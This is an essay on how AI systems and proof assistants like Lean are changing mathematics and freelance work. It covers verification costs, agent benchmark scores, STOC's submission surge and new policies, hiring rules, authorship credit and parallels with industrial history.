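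Sampling works if the tasks are uniform and a single error can't do much damage. A new model or an unfamiliar kind of request requires a new sample. If each error costs $1 million, a 1% error rate means an average loss of $10,000 per result, so someone still has to read every result. Catalini and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for varied, high-stakes work, such as legal advice or bridge design.

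Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A model can practise on any task whose results a program can score, as AlphaProof did with Lean. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes much the same argument and calls verifiability the best predictor of which work AI will do well.

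In the threshold formula, a cheap check therefore lowers the cost of review and, through training, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Mathematics with a proof assistant has both advantages, while software has them only as far as its tests and specifications cover what users need. Mertens and colleagues found high success rates on open-ended work that only a person could judge, so Wei's law doesn't mean that AI fails at all tasks that lack a cheap check.

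### Freelance projects as a test

The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

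These scores count successes and leave out what the attempts cost, but they do show how much a client could afford to spend. Suppose a freelancer charges $600. A client who tries an agent first, and hires the freelancer if the result isn't good enough, pays a for the attempt, v to judge it, and $600 with probability 1 − p. This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer if

a + v < 600p

At 2.5%, the client can spend up to $15 on the attempt and on judging it, compared with about $248 at 41.3%. An hour of the client's time could easily use up the $15, so in 2025 an agent was hardly ever worth trying on such projects, even for free, whereas in late 2026 it often is.

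The jump is evidence against the expectation that AI will spread slowly, at least for work of this kind. It took 13 months and came from general models, with no custom system for each client. It was also much faster than the eight to ten percentage points a year that Mertens and colleagues measured. They describe progress as a rising tide that gradually lifts performance on all tasks, and they found little evidence of sudden waves, but progress on these projects looks more like a wave. The difference may come from the stricter standard here, since a long project fails if any important part of it does, or from the fact that Mertens and colleagues' data stop in 2025.

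The projects are limited to what a freelancer can do from a written brief, so the index provides little evidence about work that requires inside knowledge of a company. Clients also still have to check every result, because at a 41.3% success rate they would reject nearly three in five.

Wei's prediction about the order of automation holds up well. In 2025, AI systems could prove nearly all the miniF2F contest problems, while the best agent could complete one in 40 freelance projects. The contest problems are also much shorter than the freelance projects, so ease of checking may not explain the whole difference. Within only about a year, agents had also made large gains on work that no program can grade reliably.

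### Whether today's prices cover costs

All these comparisons use the prices AI companies charge, which could rise if the companies are selling at a loss. The best available evidence of what models cost to run comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and few of them have a reason to charge less than that cost for long.

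Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year among open models and 5.3-fold among all models, which suggests that most of the fall came from real cost savings. On a set of contest mathematics problems, the figures were 4.7 and 11.7, so the developers of closed models may have accepted lower profits, or losses, to compete.

The price of an open model may cover the cost of running it, but it needn't cover the cost of training, which somebody else has already paid. A company that trains its own models has to recover its training costs eventually, but it can't raise prices without limit because customers can switch to an open model that is nearly as good. In November 2025, open models already offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models achieved the highest scores. A price rise for closed models would therefore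 mainly affect people who need the best model.

Subscription prices are less reliable than list prices. For the Isabelle topology project, the cost at list prices was 56 times the subscription cost. If subscribers had to pay list prices, and those fell fivefold a year, it would take two and a half years for the work to become as cheap again. At the same rate, a doubling of list prices would take about five months to reverse. In the two-hour programming example, an attempt costs $9.60 after two years, and the task would stay automated unless that rose above $90, when a person would become cheaper.

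## 2026: who checks mathematics now, and how far the factory comparison holds

With a good AI model, a mathematician can now produce proofs faster than colleagues can read them. A kernel can check that each step follows, but somebody still has to decide whether a result is new and important, and whether the author understands it. In 2026 conferences and universities started changing how they make these judgments. Their experience helps test the four predictions suggested by the history of machinery.

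### More papers than reviewers can read

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. Even with the limits, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year, and the machine-learning conference ICLR went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000.

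STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, each member has about 50 reviews to do, compared with 24 for 800 papers. Members can ask outsiders to help, but the outsiders have their own papers to write and review.

The load could keep rising even if authors write no faster, because rejected papers come back. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a conference accepts 200 papers a year and authors resubmit half of the rest. Of 800 submissions, 300 are then old papers and 500 are new. If the total jumps to 1,665, there are 1,365 new ones. With the same number of new papers the next year, the conference would receive

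1,365 + (1,665 − 200)/2 ≈ 2,100

and the total would eventually level off at 2,530.

STOC's committee also worried that speakers might be unable to answer basic questions at the meeting, because AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author can therefore submit at most five papers. Authors' names and papers are public, which also lets reviewers use language models without breaking confidentiality. Authors may use the models too, but both authors and reviewers must disclose their use.

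Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI can help with the slides, but a person must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video is a sensible test because making one takes an afternoon for an author who understands the paper and much longer for one who doesn't. It is far from foolproof, since an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take 694 hours to watch, so reviewers will probably watch only those for papers they already doubt.

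The five-paper limit is less effective against many newcomers with one paper each. ICLR allows established authors 20 papers but allows only one for people who have never published at a major AI conference. That rule targets newcomers more directly, but it also restricts honest beginners.

None of STOC's changes gives formal proofs a special role. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can check every result they need, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a Lean proof, the author's identity matters much less. STOC, however, has stopped hiding authors' names because it wants people to stand behind their work, and Lean's kernel can't check whether they do.

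### Hiring on three papers

Universities have a similar problem when hiring. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for example with a blackboard talk.

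The limit removes most of the reward for producing papers in bulk, since a fourth paper helps only if it is better than one of the other three. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that British university assessments and German and Dutch funding agencies already judge people on a few selected works. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on used a three-paper limit, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

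But by itself, the limit could favour whoever can pay for the most attempts. Suppose 5% of a model's results would impress a committee. A candidate who generates ten results has about a 1% chance of getting at least three impressive ones, while one who generates 100 has an 88% chance. Fortnow asks whether departments would be rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. Asking candidates to disclose their use of AI won't solve this, because they will word the disclosures carefully once jobs depend on them, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters too. The test of understanding is therefore the more important half of the proposal, but unlike the limit, it takes up the committee's time.

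In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks institutions to act without waiting for one another. Harlev wants hiring committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they expect to stay valuable, and then to hire on that basis. The request is reasonable because a student who starts a thesis now will look for a job under hiring criteria that committees have not yet set.

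### Lean in daily research

For some mathematicians, checking has become part of writing the paper. Taylor works on partial differential equations, where a paper of more than 100 pages typically divides into five or six largely separate parts that must all fit together. Taylor uses Lean to set "checkpoints" along the way. If each of six parts has a 10% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that all six are sound is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An author who has verified the first part can take more risks with the second.

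Taylor lets the AI write everything when he wants to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. When he wants to explore how a proof or a whole field fits together, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He still thinks formalizing by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces the writer to find the best way to state and prove it.

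In February 2026 the AI's code was extremely poor, but by November it was much better. More than a dozen people in Taylor's field have now verified papers. His colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz put the core theory of their subject, Banach lattices, into a reusable library within two months. Another colleague, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines. These mathematicians are enthusiasts with access to the best models, so other fields may not move as fast.

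After the Fermat run, Buzzard wrote that formalization of modern research would start happening on the fly, The Next Web reports. If the kernel checked the steps, which people find the most tedious part of refereeing, referees would have more time to judge whether a result is interesting. Someone would still need to read the paper.

### Whether theorems were ever the product

Many mathematicians think the main purpose of a proof has always been to help its reader understand. After OpenAI released manuscripts in October, the Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin said, "They have annihilated my field of research." *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him and describes the grief of others. Their reaction makes little sense if mathematics is only a collection of true statements, since the release had just added to it.

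Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as a by-product. Checking that a proof is correct is now cheaper than reading it, connecting it to other results, repairing it and teaching it, and hardly anybody pays for those tasks directly. Producing proofs faster may therefore widen the gap between what has been proved and what anyone understands.

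The best example in Collas's essay is from the 1970s and involves no AI. William Thurston proved so much about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that the field emptied within a couple of years. People advised one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although there was plenty left to discover.

David Bessis, a former mathematician, reaches a similar view from his own papers. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was finding definitions that made it easy to state. He then used one of those definitions to settle a famous conjecture, which made his reputation. In his view, mathematicians rewarded theorems because a hard theorem was good evidence that somebody had a new idea. AI can now produce the theorem without the idea, he argues, so a hard theorem is no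 longer good evidence of one.

Bessis also warned in April that an AI company might prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year, in two million lines of Lean. Bessis (2026) recounts in *Beyond the theorem economy* that the proof, 17 million lines long, came seven months later, two days after he gave a talk on the subject in Paris.

Collas goes too far by claiming that a machine's proof adds nothing to what the field understands. The people who formalized the four-colour theorem and Scholze's theorem found simpler arguments along the way, and Taylor uses formal proofs to explore. Collas does accept that a student can now test an idea in an afternoon instead of months. Whether understanding grows depends on whether people have time and a reason to study what the machines produce. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is more optimistic about AI's broader uses in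 mathematics but acknowledges that the future feels dangerously uncertain to students.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should openly change what they reward. If someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. This is a convincing defence of changing the standard, but it doesn't settle who should pay for work whose value mathematicians assign themselves. Braverman does point out that the cost is small, because the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians.

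### Who gets the credit

Ochigame foresaw part of this dispute in 2023. Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first, and they have no settled way to reward whoever formalizes the proof later. If formal proof became compulsory, the credit might go to the first formal version, or it might stay with the first written proof while mathematicians waited for it to be formalized.

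In Bessis's account of the sphere-packing project, Math, Inc. built on the volunteers' earlier work and then took the prize for the first formalization of a Fields Medal result. He argues that once the race was won, no reward remained for cleaning up the code. He expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can read, and "Mathslop", a mass of correct results that nobody has understood.

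New kinds of work also raise the question of who counts as an author. Ochigame recalls that a physics laboratory at Stanford drew up rules in 1988 that made physicists authors of all physics papers and left engineers off most of them. Mathematicians could end up treating programmers the same way. STOC requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the paper. But OpenAI claimed no human authorship for the ten solutions it published in August. That was honest, but as Collas says, it left readers with nobody to write to about the solutions.

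Ochigame also worried that computing power would become an advantage in finding theorems, and that researchers would depend on companies for it. The worry was justified, since the largest results of 2026 came from companies. Subscriptions have since given many individuals access to good models, though the companies can change the terms.

### Relative prices

The spinning jenny spread where labour was expensive compared with the machine. By the same logic, firms that pay engineers to verify designs should adopt formal proof earlier than journals with unpaid referees. Adoption has roughly followed this pattern, since Intel was paying for formal proofs decades ago and STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, still doesn't ask for them.

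*Beyond the Library* spent an average of $1,954 a paper, at list prices, on formalizing main theorems. Doing the same for 1,665 conference submissions would cost roughly $3.3 million. If three reviewers each spend ten hours on a paper and their time is worth $200 an hour, reviewing all the submissions takes about $10 million worth of time. Formalization would pay for itself if it saved a third of those hours, but the conference would have to pay the $3.3 million, and it doesn't pay reviewers for their time.

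The largest formalizations don't fit the prediction. Anthropic had no referees to replace when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Ochigame noted in 2023 that companies fund automated mathematics partly to show what their AI can do and to attract investment. Collas adds that a proof checker gives a company unlimited feedback for training models. Neither benefit depends on a mathematician's pay, so relative prices are a better explanation of who routinely uses formal proof than of who produces the largest formalizations.

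### Standards paid for in advance

The American army paid for interchangeable parts long before they were cheap because it wanted weapons it could repair in the field. The early sponsors of formal proof also had goals other than cheap refereeing. Ochigame traces much of the early work on verifying programs to the US military, especially the National Security Agency, which cared about computer security. Microsoft later paid for much of Lean's development.

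The benefits went largely to latecomers, as they did with the armouries' methods. The big Lean projects relied on Mathlib's clean definitions. Bessis argues that AI systems could not have formalized anything without them, but that is too strong, since Urban's agent formalized much of a topology textbook in a little-known system.

The factory comparison holds less well for funding. The army bought its gauges, whereas volunteers wrote much of Mathlib, often for enjoyment. Taylor says people compare writing Lean proofs to playing an addictive strategy game. Volunteers can lose interest, and Collas warns that shared infrastructure deteriorates unnoticed when nobody funds its upkeep.

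Agents may also make it less necessary to pay for prerequisites in advance. On the Fermat project, they wrote the missing ones as they went, like a factory making its gauges during production. Those prerequisites were hard to reuse, so for now somebody still has to pay separately for a good standard.

### Splitting the work by grade

The example of de Prony's office suggested that people would divide proof work into grades and that machines would start with the lowest. Machines did start there, with tactics that filled in small steps. De Moura, Lean's creator, has compared the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world fill in the gaps. In Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's statement of the classification theorem, AI systems go further and write and maintain all the code, while people direct and review the plans.

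Machines reached the higher grades of work faster than the history suggested they would. People still planned calculations in the 1930s, well over a century after de Prony. But in the 2022 *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* experiments, a language model's draft proofs were already about as useful as human ones. Four years later, people contributed a one-line statement and a few priorities to the Fermat run.

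The reason for dividing the work has changed too. Babbage's saving came from paying adders less than mathematicians. If all the agents run on the same model, the main reason to divide a job is to keep each conversation short. Using cheaper models for easy steps also saves some money.

The predicted new work has appeared, and people are needed to read formal statements, plan libraries and explain machine proofs. So far, these are mostly extra duties for people who already have a post.

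### Gains that wait for reorganization

Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after owners rearranged the buildings. The Fermat agents followed a similar pattern over a much shorter time. They failed in a badly organized project and succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, though other things changed at the same time.

Human institutions have been slower. The Next Web reported that Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed changes open in September, with more than 600 in the active review queue. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of it has been poor. The Fermat code could not go into Mathlib as it stood. STOC papers must still contain every proof needed to evaluate them, so a formal version gives the author more work without reducing the reviewer's.

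This fits the prediction, but the evidence is early. A conference has no building to replace, and STOC rewrote its rules within a single year, which suggests that the wait could be much shorter than the roughly forty years factories took.

### Free copies, early inspection and single orders

The factory comparison fails most clearly because anyone can copy a checked proof for free, whereas each additional pound of yarn has to be spun. Suppose a formal proof costs $2,000 and saves each of 50 readers $100 of checking. Together they save $5,000, but no single reader would pay $2,000 to save $100. The jenny calculation doesn't account for this, because the spinner who bought the machine kept the savings.

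De Prony's tables are a better comparison than yarn. One office calculated them once, any number of navigators could have used them, and a government had to pay. Using a copied proof still takes work, because somebody has to update the code as Lean changes, and each person who wants to understand the argument has to learn it.

The order of events also differed, since spinning machines came long before machines that could inspect yarn, while software could check proofs decades before it could write useful ones. Ochigame offers a partial counterexample in the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in 1956, eleven years before the proof checker Automath. But early programs like this proved only simple theorems, so they hardly count as mechanized production.

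In the armouries, John Hall's gauges made inspection routine while making the parts was still slow and expensive, and large savings came much later. Early inspection had a further advantage for proofs, because a hundred failed attempts waste only computing, whereas a hundred bad parts waste metal and labour. Checkers also made it possible to train systems such as AlphaProof, which helps explain why proof production improved so fast once it started.

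Finally, people keep buying cloth because it wears out, but they need only one formal proof of a theorem. Once Fermat's Last Theorem has a formal proof, a second copy has almost no value. If the market were only for formal proofs of old theorems, demand would eventually run out.

But people also want better versions of existing proofs. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes a project led by Terence Tao that formalized a theorem in Lean with a bound of 2K¹². Another mathematician later changed one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 and improved the bound to 2K¹¹, which is ten times smaller when K is 10. Updating the Lean proof took little work because Lean shows exactly which steps a change breaks. The Riemann hypothesis had a second, much shorter formal proof within five days.

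Demand for proofs is more regular in software, since every new version of a program may need a new one. In pure mathematics, authors can keep producing new theorems while computing is cheap, but each theorem is worth less if nobody has time to read it. Judging by STOC's 1,665 submissions, there will probably be a shortage of readers before there is a shortage of theorems.
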